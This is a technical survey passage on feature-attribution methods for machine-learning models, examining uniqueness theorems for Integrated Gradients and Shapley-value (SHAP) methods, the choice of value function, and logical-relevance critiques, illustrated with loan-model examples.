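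Friedman's theorem is about dividing a cost among people who each demand some amount of a service. The cost is zero when nobody demands anything, it never falls when someone demands more, and it changes smoothly. Nobody's share may be negative. Under these assumptions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature's value reverses direction along it.

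Sundararajan and colleagues applied the cost-sharing theorem to attribution, arguing that cost sharing is attribution with a baseline of zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem's other assumptions matter too. Attribution has to allow negative scores because a model's output can fall as a feature rises, but the theorem relied on a ban on negative shares to exclude paths that double back.

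Their counterexample uses f = a × b, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0):

- On the way up, a is zero, so the output stays at 0.
- On the way across, b is 1, so a's rise adds 1 to the output and a gets a score of 1.
- On the way down, a is 1, so b's fall takes the 1 away again and b gets −1.

The scores of 1 and −1 sum to zero, which is the change in output, and the method satisfies all four axioms. No average over monotone paths can produce these scores, because b has the same value at both endpoints and so stays constant along every monotone path.

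Adding the sensitivity axiom doesn't solve the problem, because it applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline. A method could use straight lines in those cases and follow roundabout paths in all others. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), for example, a path could go clockwise round the square 1,000 times before taking the diagonal. Each lap adds 1 to a's score and subtracts 1 from b's, so the final scores are 1,000.5 and −999.5, even though the model's output rose only from 0 to 1. This method satisfies all five axioms that the 2017 paper uses to reject other methods.

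Lundstrom and colleagues repair the step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. In the counterexample, raising a never lowers a × b, so b's score of −1 breaks the axiom. With it, they prove that the remaining methods are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The proof's main idea is to add a steep linear function to the model, so that the sum never falls and Friedman's theorem applies to it, and then to subtract the linear function's scores, which the axioms already fix.

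The repaired result excludes the absurd cases, because on a monotone path no score can exceed the feature's change times the model's steepest slope in that feature. It still allows many methods, including IG, the Shapley value and every method that changes the features one at a time in a fixed order. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not.

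### Why symmetry does not force a straight line

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the model's output. The Symmetry axiom requires them to get equal scores when they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input.

To show that only the straight path preserves symmetry, Sundararajan and colleagues consider a path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) with a stretch where one feature has a higher value than another. They construct a symmetric model that is flat before and after that stretch and behaves like a product of the two features during it. In a product, each feature's slope is the other's value, so the feature with the lower value gets the higher score, and symmetry fails. Lerma and Lucas found and corrected an inconsistency in the model's definition, but the idea works for these endpoints.

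When two features start or finish at different values, symmetry doesn't require the path between them to be straight. Lerma and Lucas gave a formula for paths that are straight only where symmetry requires it. They state that these paths are monotone, but the one from (0, 0) to (1, 3) is not, because both features first drop below zero.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a cleaner example in an appendix to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. For features between 0 and 1, the path is

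γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Two features that change by the same amount have the same exponent, so they change at the same rate and symmetry holds. Features that change by different amounts have different exponents. For a × b between (0, 0) and (1, ½), the exponents are 1 and ¼, so b gets most of its increase early, while a is still small. The scores are 0.4 for a and 0.1 for b, whereas IG gives 0.25 to each. Both methods preserve symmetry and follow a single monotone path.

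A stronger symmetry axiom also fails to single out Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that when two interchangeable features swap their values in both the baseline and the input, their scores swap too. Another method can satisfy this by following a path other than the straight line for one baseline and input, and the mirror image of that path when the two features' values are swapped.

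These rival paths are artificial. Lerma and Lucas say this about their own paths and see no reason to give up straight lines without a justification. But that leaves simplicity as the argument for straight lines, and the 2017 theorem was meant to provide a stronger one.

### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn posted their paper in 2023, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025. It gives four sets of conditions that only IG satisfies, wherever IG is defined.

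| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Those that follow a single monotone path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All | Completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity, plus non-decreasing positivity if the network has ReLUs |
| All, but only for very smooth (analytic) models | Division of products in proportion to exponents, and continuity under polynomial approximation |

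*Affine scale invariance* means that a change of units must not affect the scores. If a lender converts debts from dollars to euros and adjusts the model to match, every applicant's scores should stay the same. The bent path violates this axiom. In the example with scores of 0.4 and 0.1, measuring b in units half as large turns the input (1, ½) into (1, 1), which makes the path straight and changes both scores to 0.25.

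The axiom requires a path method to use one shape of path everywhere, stretched to fit the endpoints. Symmetry makes that shape a diagonal between (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), and a stretched diagonal is still a straight line. This completes the second step of the 2017 argument, but only for methods that follow a single path. The Shapley value also satisfies both axioms, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it averages many paths. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this exception. They objected that the Shapley value takes too much computation for an image with 10,000 pixels, and that it runs the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike the training data. These objections are reasonable, but they are practical ones, and the first weakens as the number of features falls, so speed is no reason to choose IG for a credit model with ten features.

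*Proportionality* does exclude the Shapley value. For models that depend only on the sum of their features, it requires scores proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero. Suppose a lender penalises combined debt above 2 on two credit cards, with a penalty of ReLU(a + b − 2) for debts a and b. An applicant who owes 1 on the first card and 2 on the second has a penalty of 1. IG assigns ⅓ of it to the first card and ⅔ to the second, as proportionality requires. The Shapley value assigns ½ to each, because neither debt alone would incur a penalty.

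The axiom comes from cost sharing, where the features might be dollars that different people invest. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that at first glance it seems to make more sense there than in machine learning. Combined with affine scale invariance, it also covers logistic regression and any other model that applies a curve to a weighted sum. For these models, it requires each feature's score to be proportional to its weight times its change, which many users would expect.

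*Symmetric monotonicity* constrains each feature's score per unit, which is its score divided by the feature's change. If feature i's slope in one model is never greater than feature j's slope in another, then i's score per unit must not be greater than j's. A feature that hasn't changed must score zero.

This is enough to determine the scores for a²b. The slope for b is a², which is also the slope for a in the one-feature model a³/3. At (1, 1), completeness and the dummy axiom fix a's score in that model at ⅓. Symmetric monotonicity then requires b to score ⅓ in a²b, which leaves ⅔ for a. In effect, the axiom makes a feature's score depend only on its slopes and its change. Someone who thinks a and b should get equal credit because they are equally necessary to the product has no reason to accept the axiom.

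The last set of conditions assumes most of its conclusion, because it starts from IG's rule for products of powers and extends that rule to models that sums of such products can approximate. It is a useful description of what IG does, but it gives little independent reason to choose IG.

### How later work treats the claim

Several later papers look for better paths than the straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces some of the noise in IG's heatmaps to places on the line where the model has steep slopes in directions that hardly affect the output along the line. Pixels unrelated to the prediction can pick up scores there. Guided IG starts from the baseline and at each step moves only the pixels with the smallest slopes, in practice a tenth of them. Because the path depends on the model, Guided IG is not guaranteed to satisfy linearity.

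They compared the heatmaps with human annotations of the images, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one ImageNet classifier, Guided IG scored 0.712 and IG scored 0.655. An edge detector that ignores the classifier scored 0.610, and on the Open Images dataset it beat IG by 0.606 to 0.557. On retinal scans, Guided IG scored only 0.619 to IG's 0.833, but it rose to 0.863 when the researchers made its path return to the straight line at 20 points. As with hand-drawn boxes, agreement with annotations is weak evidence of faithfulness. Still, a proof that IG is unique evidently doesn't guarantee that its heatmaps will score much better than an edge detector's on this measure.

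Kapishnikov and colleagues add that their method preserves symmetry without contradicting IG's uniqueness, because IG preserves symmetry for every function. The counterexample of Lerma and Lucas also preserves symmetry for every function. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) still cite the 2017 theorem as proof that IG is the only path-based method that preserves symmetry.

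Salek and Enguehard propose Geodesic IG, which uses a path chosen to avoid steep regions of the model. They argue that it is the only path method satisfying a new axiom, which requires the absolute values of the scores to sum to the absolute change in output. The axiom is meant to stop large positive and negative scores from cancelling out.

The linear loan model shows that the claim is false. Suppose the baseline applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 10, and another applicant has an income of 80 and a debt of 30. The higher income adds 20 points and the higher debt removes 40, so the output falls by 20. Every path gives these two scores because the model is linear. Their absolute values sum to 60, but the output changes by only 20, so no path method satisfies the axiom here. The proof assumes that the path always moves in the direction of the gradient or directly against it. From this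 baseline, such a path would raise income while lowering debt, or the reverse, and would never reach an applicant with more of both. The axiom is also undesirable in this case, because a lender should be able to tell the applicant that income helped and debt hurt.

The paper does identify a real weakness of IG. With a black baseline, a black pixel is the same as the baseline, so IG always gives it a score of zero. In a photograph of black jets, the jets therefore score zero even though they are what the classifier recognises. A path method can give such a pixel a non-zero score only by brightening it and then darkening it again, which no monotone path does. Non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that repaired the first uniqueness step, therefore rules out the fixed paths that could give the jets a non-zero score. A different baseline would avoid the conflict.

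Salek and Enguehard masked the highest-scoring pixels in each of 100 photographs and measured the fall in the predicted probability. Their summary score was 0.27 for Geodesic IG and 0.21 for IG, and they gave no confidence intervals. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, and IG took about one second.

### Applying the method inside a network

Researchers also use IG to study a network's internal parts. One technique, conductance, follows a single internal neuron as the input moves along the straight line. It multiplies each small change in the neuron's value by the slope of the output with respect to that neuron, then adds up the products. The total is the part of the output's change that passes through the neuron. Conductance is therefore a path method on the internal values, but its path need not be monotone, because the neuron's value may rise and fall along the way. Lundstrom and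 colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful.

They tested conductance on ResNet-152, an image classifier, by switching off neurons in order of their average conductance. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring first generally preserved it better than random removal. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference. The early-layer result is useful evidence for the method because accuracy doesn't depend on IG.

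A second experiment used a photograph of two traffic lights. The researchers ranked neurons by their contribution to IG's scores around one light and switched off the top 1%. The classifier's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the IG heatmap shifted to the other light. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers used IG both to choose the neurons and to measure the effect.

The forum post *Interpretability* applies IG between two layers to measure how much a feature in one contributes to a feature in the other. Its example is a multilayer perceptron, which language models also contain. The straight line runs between two sets of internal values instead of two inputs, so it may pass through values that no real input would produce. The post repeats the claim that Friedman's theorem leaves only path methods, but it also argues for IG on the grounds that it is consistent under changes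 of coordinates.

That argument suits internal layers better than loan applications. Income and debt are separate quantities with their own meanings, but a layer's individual neurons may not be the right units of analysis, and researchers often describe the layer's values in other coordinates. A straight line stays straight under any linear change of coordinates, but the Shapley value's paths depend on the choice of coordinates because they change one coordinate at a time.

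### What uniqueness is worth

A correct uniqueness theorem is useful when people disagree about methods, because it shows which axioms each of them must reject. Someone who prefers the Shapley value's answer for min(a, b) can keep completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity, but has to reject proportionality and symmetric monotonicity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat their theorems this way. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and expect that other properties, suited to other uses, would rule out IG and lead to a different method.

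The theorems also take the baseline as given, so a lender that chooses IG because of the proofs still has to decide which applicants to use as the baseline.

IG can be useful without the uniqueness proofs. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts how molecules behave and noticed that atoms with different neighbours were getting identical scores. The cause was that the architecture failed to combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. They could confirm this flaw by inspecting the network, so the finding didn't depend on whether IG was the only method to satisfy the axioms. An applicant who reads that collateral scored zero can't check the score this way, and may conclude that withdrawing the collateral is safe.

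## Shapley axioms and the choice of what an absent feature means

Integrated Gradients requires gradients, so it can't explain a decision tree, whose output changes in jumps. SHAP works for any kind of model because it uses the Shapley value, which requires only the model's outputs. Its advocates rely on a uniqueness theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953. That theorem is about cooperative games, and to treat a model as a game, someone must first decide what it outputs when some of its features are absent.

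### The four axioms and the proof

A cooperative game has n players and a function v that assigns a worth v(S) to every group S of them. A method for dividing the worth of the whole group N gives each player i a score φᵢ. Shapley's axioms are:

- *Efficiency*: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty group.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group containing neither of them get equal scores.
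- *Dummy*: a player who adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- *Additivity*: a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's scores in each.

Only one method satisfies all four:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i. The bracket is what i adds to S, and the fraction in front is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore averages i's contribution over all orders.

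The uniqueness proof uses unanimity games. A unanimity game assigns a value c to any group that contains every member of some team T, and zero to all other groups. The axioms determine every player's score in such a game. Players outside T are dummies and score zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so by efficiency each scores c divided by the size of T.

Every other game is a sum of unanimity games. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives a three-player example. Alone, the players are worth 1, 2 and 4. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 3, players 1 and 3 are worth 5, players 2 and 3 are worth 7, and all three are worth 8. Each group is worth the sum of its members' individual values, except that the two groups containing both players 2 and 3 are worth 1 more. So the game is the sum of three one-player games worth 1,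 2 and 4, and a game worth 1 when players 2 and 3 are both present. By additivity, the players' scores are 1, 2.5 and 4.5. Any game can be broken down like this in exactly one way, so the axioms determine every score.

### SHAP's three properties

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, restated the theorem for models. They represent an input by a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present, and they ask for three properties:

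- *Local accuracy*: the scores, plus the output with no features present, sum to the model's output.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is missing from the input scores zero.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's score must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee rely on a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young, who showed that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition like consistency. They left symmetry out of their own list because they thought the other properties implied it. They therefore concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

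That conclusion is wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, worked out the details. Suppose a model outputs 3 with two features present, 1 with either of them alone, and 0 with neither. One rule removes the features in a fixed order and scores each by how much its removal lowers the output. If feature 1 is removed first, it scores 2 and feature 2 scores 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1.5. The fixed-order rule isn't symmetric, but it is locally accurate, and it is consistent because each score is a single contribution, which can't fall if all of the feature's contributions rise or stay the same.

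Restoring symmetry can create a conflict when an input has missing features. A present feature and a missing one may add the same amounts to every group. Missingness then requires a score of zero for the missing feature, symmetry requires the same score for the present one, and the scores no longer sum to the output. Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to present features. The thesis also corrects the printed formula, whose weights count missing features. In one example with two of three features present, the printed formula gives scores that sum to 1 when the output has risen by 2. The theorem holds with these repairs. For inputs with no missing features, the restrictions have no effect, and the only real change is the added assumption of symmetry.

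Even the repaired theorem doesn't cover every method with SHAP in its name. Deep SHAP, a fast version for neural networks, computes Shapley values one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, those two features get ¼ each and x₃ gets ½. Like AttnLRP's scores, these scores change with the order of multiplication, so they violate implementation invariance as well as symmetry.

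### From a model to a game

A game assigns a worth to every group of players, but most models accept only complete inputs. To get a game from a model, someone has to choose a value function, which gives the output when only the features in S are present. Three are common:

- *Conditional*: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the model's average output over cases that share the present features' values.
- *Single-baseline*: v(S) = f(x_S, x′), with absent features taking their values from one baseline input x′.
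- *Random-baseline*: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′)], with absent features taking their values from inputs X′ drawn from the data, whatever the present features are. Many papers call this version marginal or interventional.

The model's output is 50 + income − 2 × debt, and the refused loan applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 30. Suppose only the income is present. With the approved applicant's debt of 10 as the baseline, the output is 70. Drawing debts from all applicants, who owe 20 on average, gives an average output of 50. The conditional version draws debts only from applicants with an income of 40. If they owe 25 on average, it gives 40.

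Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version. Because its averages are hard to estimate, they then assume that the features are independent, which turns it into the random-baseline version. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two versions are the same when features are independent, but few datasets have independent features. The software that made SHAP popular therefore usually computed values different from those given by SHAP's definition.

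Gevaert and Saeys list fifteen methods based on Shapley values, which use nine different ways to remove features, including retraining the model without the feature. Some methods draw each absent feature separately, which also removes the dependence among the absent features. If a model multiplies two 0/1 features that are always equal, and are 0 and 1 equally often, drawing them separately lowers its average output from ½ to ¼, which changes the total to be divided among the features.

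Each of these value functions defines a game, and Shapley's theorem holds for all of these games, so it can't be used to choose between the value functions.

### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi use the model f = y², which takes features x and y but ignores x, to show how much attributions depend on this choice. Nearly all the data points are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers. The point to explain, (5, 5), occurs very rarely.

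| | Conditional | Single baseline (1, 1) | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Output with x only | 25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Output with y only | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Output with both | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Score of x | 11.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of y | 11.25 | 24 | 22.5 |

In the conditional column, learning that x is 5 also tells you that y is 5, because the two only occur together. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole 22.5, so each gets 11.25 on average over both orders. Shapley's dummy axiom still holds because x adds value in the game v, but the dummy axiom fails for the model f, which is the version users care about.

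Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. Another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples is the model 100x + y with three equally common inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional score of y is about 16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1), even though y and the output are both higher at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 only occurs with x = 1, so observing y = 0 raises the expected output. A reader of these scores would think that increasing y lowers the model's output.

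To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The fitted model uses three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version still gave the other seven non-zero scores, while the single-baseline version gave them zero.

Part of the trouble there was estimation. The scores were computed by averaging the model's output over patients with exactly the same values as the patient in question, and precise measurements rarely coincide. If every value is unique, the first feature in any order identifies the patient and is credited with the whole difference, so all ten features end up with equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Counting near matches instead of exact ones helped, but the scores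 then depended on how near a match had to be. A better estimator could fix this problem, but not the one in the y² example, where the probabilities are known exactly.

Sundararajan and Najmi's further claim that conditional scores violate linearity is less convincing. Linearity holds for any fixed list of features, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but their comparison changes the list partway through. It first treats y² as a model of y alone, where y scores 22.5, and f = x as a model of x alone, where y scores nothing. It then treats y² + x as a model of both features, where each scores 13.25. If both features are on the list throughout, each scores 11.25 for y² and 2 for f = x, which sum to 13.25.

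The example does show that a conditional score depends on which features are on the list, including ones the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, saw this in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features. When they added body mass index to the list but not to the model, it received a share of the credit and the other features' scores shrank.

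Sundararajan and Najmi address this by stating the axioms for f rather than v. They show that, under minor technical conditions, the single-baseline Shapley value is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in the explained input never lowers its score. Integrated Gradients violates this axiom. Because the theorem is about models, it closes the gap that Shapley's left open. But it assumes that an attribution compares an input with one baseline, and someone who wants to compare the input with a population has no reason to accept that assumption. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the baseline useful in itself. For example, a lender could choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age scores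 zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

### The case for intervening on the inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the random-baseline version on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. A person's income and debt may influence each other or share a cause, but anyone can enter any combination of numbers, and the program's output depends only on those numbers. They argue that to find the effect of some entries, one should fix them and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal effects, the resulting average is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], which equals the random-baseline v(S).

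If this argument is right, Lundberg and Lee's software used the correct method even though their definition was wrong, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages were making it worse. The argument is also easy to apply because it requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

Their experiments add little to it. They used linear models and took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average as the correct score. Random-baseline scores came closer to this than conditional scores did. But on a linear model, the random-baseline score is by definition that product, so the test was circular.

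Janzing and colleagues are more persuasive about symmetry. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (2, 2), the two features get different scores if their averages differ. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure, but Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. A refused applicant with a typical income and an unusually high debt would surely want the scores to differ.

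### The case against impossible inputs

The main objection to the random-baseline version is that it runs the model on inputs that can't exist. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data. If marital status is present and relationship is absent, the method may combine "never married" with "husband". The model wasn't trained on such people, yet its output for them affects the scores through the average. The conditional version avoids this by filling in absent features only with values that fit the present ones.

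No method that satisfies completeness can both avoid impossible inputs and respect the dummy axiom for f. Suppose two features are always equal, as in an example from Janzing and colleagues, and compare the models f = x₁ and f = x₂. The two models give the same output on every possible input, so a method that uses only possible inputs must give them the same scores. The dummy axiom requires x₂ to score zero in the first model and x₁ to score zero in the second. Both features would then score zero in both models, which violates completeness whenever the output differs from its average. A method that keeps completeness must therefore either rely on the model's behaviour where it has no data or give credit to features the model doesn't use.

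Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. In one of two experiments, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by random-baseline score and by conditional score. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting at the top of each ranking. Following the random-baseline ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the conditional one. This illustrates their argument more than it tests it because, as they explain, the random-baseline score for a linear model is the effect of setting a feature to its average.

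The other problem came from cancer research, where scientists want to find genes that affect the response to a drug and care little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes at each point in the ranking, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. This is better evidence, since neither method was used to determine which genes were correct. Still, Chen and colleagues found that a different model, the elastic net, already spreads credit among correlated genes, so changing the model may work as well as changing the value function.

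If a lender leaves ethnicity out of its model but includes postcodes that are closely related to it, the conditional version may still give ethnicity a substantial score. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a false alarm, because an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model takes ethnicity as an input. Chen and colleagues see it as a way to detect that the model discriminates through a proxy, although they add that an ordinary correlation analysis could do this too. Both interpretations of the score are correct, but an auditor who doesn't know which version produced it can't tell whether the model uses ethnicity directly or through a proxy.

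### Causal order and dropping symmetry

Frye and colleagues accept the conditional version but object to the symmetry axiom. If two features carry the same information, symmetry forces them to share the credit equally, even when one causes the other. Their asymmetric Shapley values replace the plain average over orders with a weighted one. A user who knows that age affects education, for instance, can give weight only to orders in which age comes before education. Age then gets credit for everything it reveals about the output, including through education, and education gets credit only for what it adds once age is known.

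In the y² example, if x causes y, then x comes first and gets the full 22.5, and y gets nothing, even though the model ignores x. This attribution is a reasonable account of where the output comes from in the world, but it plainly misdescribes the model.

Frye and colleagues state that these weighted averages are the only methods that satisfy the other three axioms. This isn't quite true, because the axioms don't rule out unwarranted negative scores. The 2017 argument for path methods has the same gap. For example, in a game whose value is 1 when both of two features are present and 0 otherwise, a rule can satisfy all three axioms and still give scores of 2 and −1, which no weighted average over orders can do. Adding an axiom against such scores still leaves a family of methods, and the user has to choose the weights.

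They tried the idea on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They averaged scores over many people and, for the asymmetric version, put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Marital status scored well above relationship in the random-baseline version, but their scores were equal in the conditional version because the two features are so closely correlated. Sex scored fairly low in the ordinary conditional version but highest of all in the asymmetric one, where it accounted for about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and its asymmetric score includes their influence. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether the network uses the entry for sex directly.

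*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that Shapley values can use causal knowledge without giving up symmetry if v(S) is defined by an intervention in the real world, where changing a cause also changes its effects. The intervention of Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, changes only an entry in the program. In the y² example, if x causes y, setting x to 5 makes y equal 5 too, and each feature scores 11.25. If y causes x, setting x has no effect on y, so x scores zero and y scores 22.5. This approach requires the user to know enough about causes to say what each intervention would do, whereas asymmetric values can use a single known ordering.

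Asymmetry also makes little sense with the random-baseline version. On a linear model, a feature's random-baseline contribution is the same in every order, so reweighting the orders doesn't change its attribution. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which uses asymmetric values on genetic data, argues more generally that anyone who accounts for the direction of influence should also account for correlation.

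### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree, even about which version is standard. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write that the random-baseline version has "proven dominant", citing its causal interpretation, its adoption by SHAP's original authors in later work and its use in the most popular software. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, write that the conditional version "has become standard" and set the other aside. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice "not a settled matter" and treats the two versions as answers to different questions, much as Chen and colleagues did. Gnasso agrees with Whitehouse and colleagues about software. Recent releases of TreeSHAP,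 a widely used program for tree models, offer two methods and default to the random-baseline one.

Much of the recent work makes each version more usable without trying to settle which is right. Conditional scores for ten features need about a thousand averages, one for each group of features. Olsen and Christensen estimate them with TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which can make predictions from a new table without further training. It matched or beat the existing methods in most of their tests. In a simulation with eight features, methods that assume normally distributed data did very well on such data and notably worse when the researchers changed the distribution. Two analysts who report conditional scores for the same model may therefore disagree because they used different estimators.

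Random-baseline scores are easier to compute, but impossible inputs are again a concern when researchers use the scores to learn about the world. Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's scores, where the scores explain the true relationship in the population and not a particular model. Their proof assumes that any mixture of two people's features could occur in a real person. The never-married husband violates this assumption. A trained model will still return an output for him, but the population has no true value to estimate.

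Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that would require studies to state their value function, because the name SHAP doesn't identify it. When features are independent, the conditional and random-baseline versions give the same scores, but those scores can still mislead.

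## Why scores that add up can misstate which features matter

Even with independent features, a feature that fixes the output by itself can get a SHAP score of zero.

Suppose a lender adds a surcharge to its interest rate. Loans with a state guarantee carry a flat surcharge of 1 percentage point to pay for the guarantee. Loans without a guarantee carry no surcharge if the borrower has put up collateral, and a surcharge of 4 points if not.

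| Surcharge | Collateral | No collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 1 | 1 |
| No guarantee | 0 | 4 |

All four cases are equally common, so the average surcharge is 1.5. A borrower with both a guarantee and collateral pays 1. Borrowers with a guarantee pay 1 on average, and borrowers with collateral pay 0.5 on average. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added.

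| | Contribution if first | Contribution if second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0 |
| Collateral | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.5 |

Collateral has no effect on a guaranteed loan, and giving up the guarantee would save this borrower one point. But the borrower would probably conclude that the collateral lowered the surcharge and the guarantee made no difference.

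The guarantee scores zero because its two contributions have opposite signs and cancel in the average. Completeness requires the scores to sum to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so collateral must score −0.5.

Writing the surcharge as a formula shows where the two contributions come from. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is

guarantee + 4 × (1 − guarantee) × (1 − collateral)

The first term is the fee, which half of all borrowers pay, so having a guarantee adds 0.5 compared with the average. The second term is a penalty for having neither form of security. The penalty averages 1 and this borrower avoids it, so the two features share a score of −1 equally. By linearity, the guarantee gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and collateral gets −0.5. The attributions for each term are sensible, but their sum is misleading because the guarantee scores 0 even though it affects both terms.

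Integrated Gradients does little better on the same formula. If the baseline is a borrower with neither form of security, it assigns −1 to the guarantee and −2 to collateral.

### Logical relevance

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues have studied such cases since 2023. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews this research and includes a table with the same pattern as the surcharges.

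Their standard comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the explained input guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal sufficient set, one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. For the borrower with both forms of security, the only abductive explanation is the set containing just the guarantee, so the guarantee is relevant and collateral is irrelevant. When outputs are numbers, the user can set a tolerance within which two predictions count as the same.

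*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) sets out the programme's premise that attribution should agree with feature selection. If no sound selection method could pick a feature, that feature should get no importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Huang and Marques-Silva, showed that exact Shapley values can violate this premise by giving irrelevant features non-zero scores and relevant ones zero. Both can happen in the same prediction, as with the surcharges. Because the values are exact, better approximation would not fix this.

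The first examples were small classifiers, which left open whether the problem also affected other models. Létoffé and colleagues describe how it extends to regression trees, models with real-valued features, and models whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input. In one tree with three features, the only relevant feature scores 0 and the two irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5. These models were constructed to produce the contradiction, so they prove that it can occur in each family but not how often it does.

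The surcharge formula shows that no method, including the Shapley value, can satisfy completeness and linearity and also give zero to every irrelevant feature. Collateral is irrelevant for the borrower with both forms of security, and it is irrelevant to the fee. By linearity, its score for the penalty term must therefore be zero, so by completeness the guarantee must receive the whole −1. Suppose another lender charges the flat fee for collateral instead. The penalty term is the same, but the guarantee is now the irrelevant feature, so collateral must receive the whole −1. Linearity requires the penalty term to have the same scores in both models, so the method must give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score in at least one of them.

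### Scores built on sufficiency

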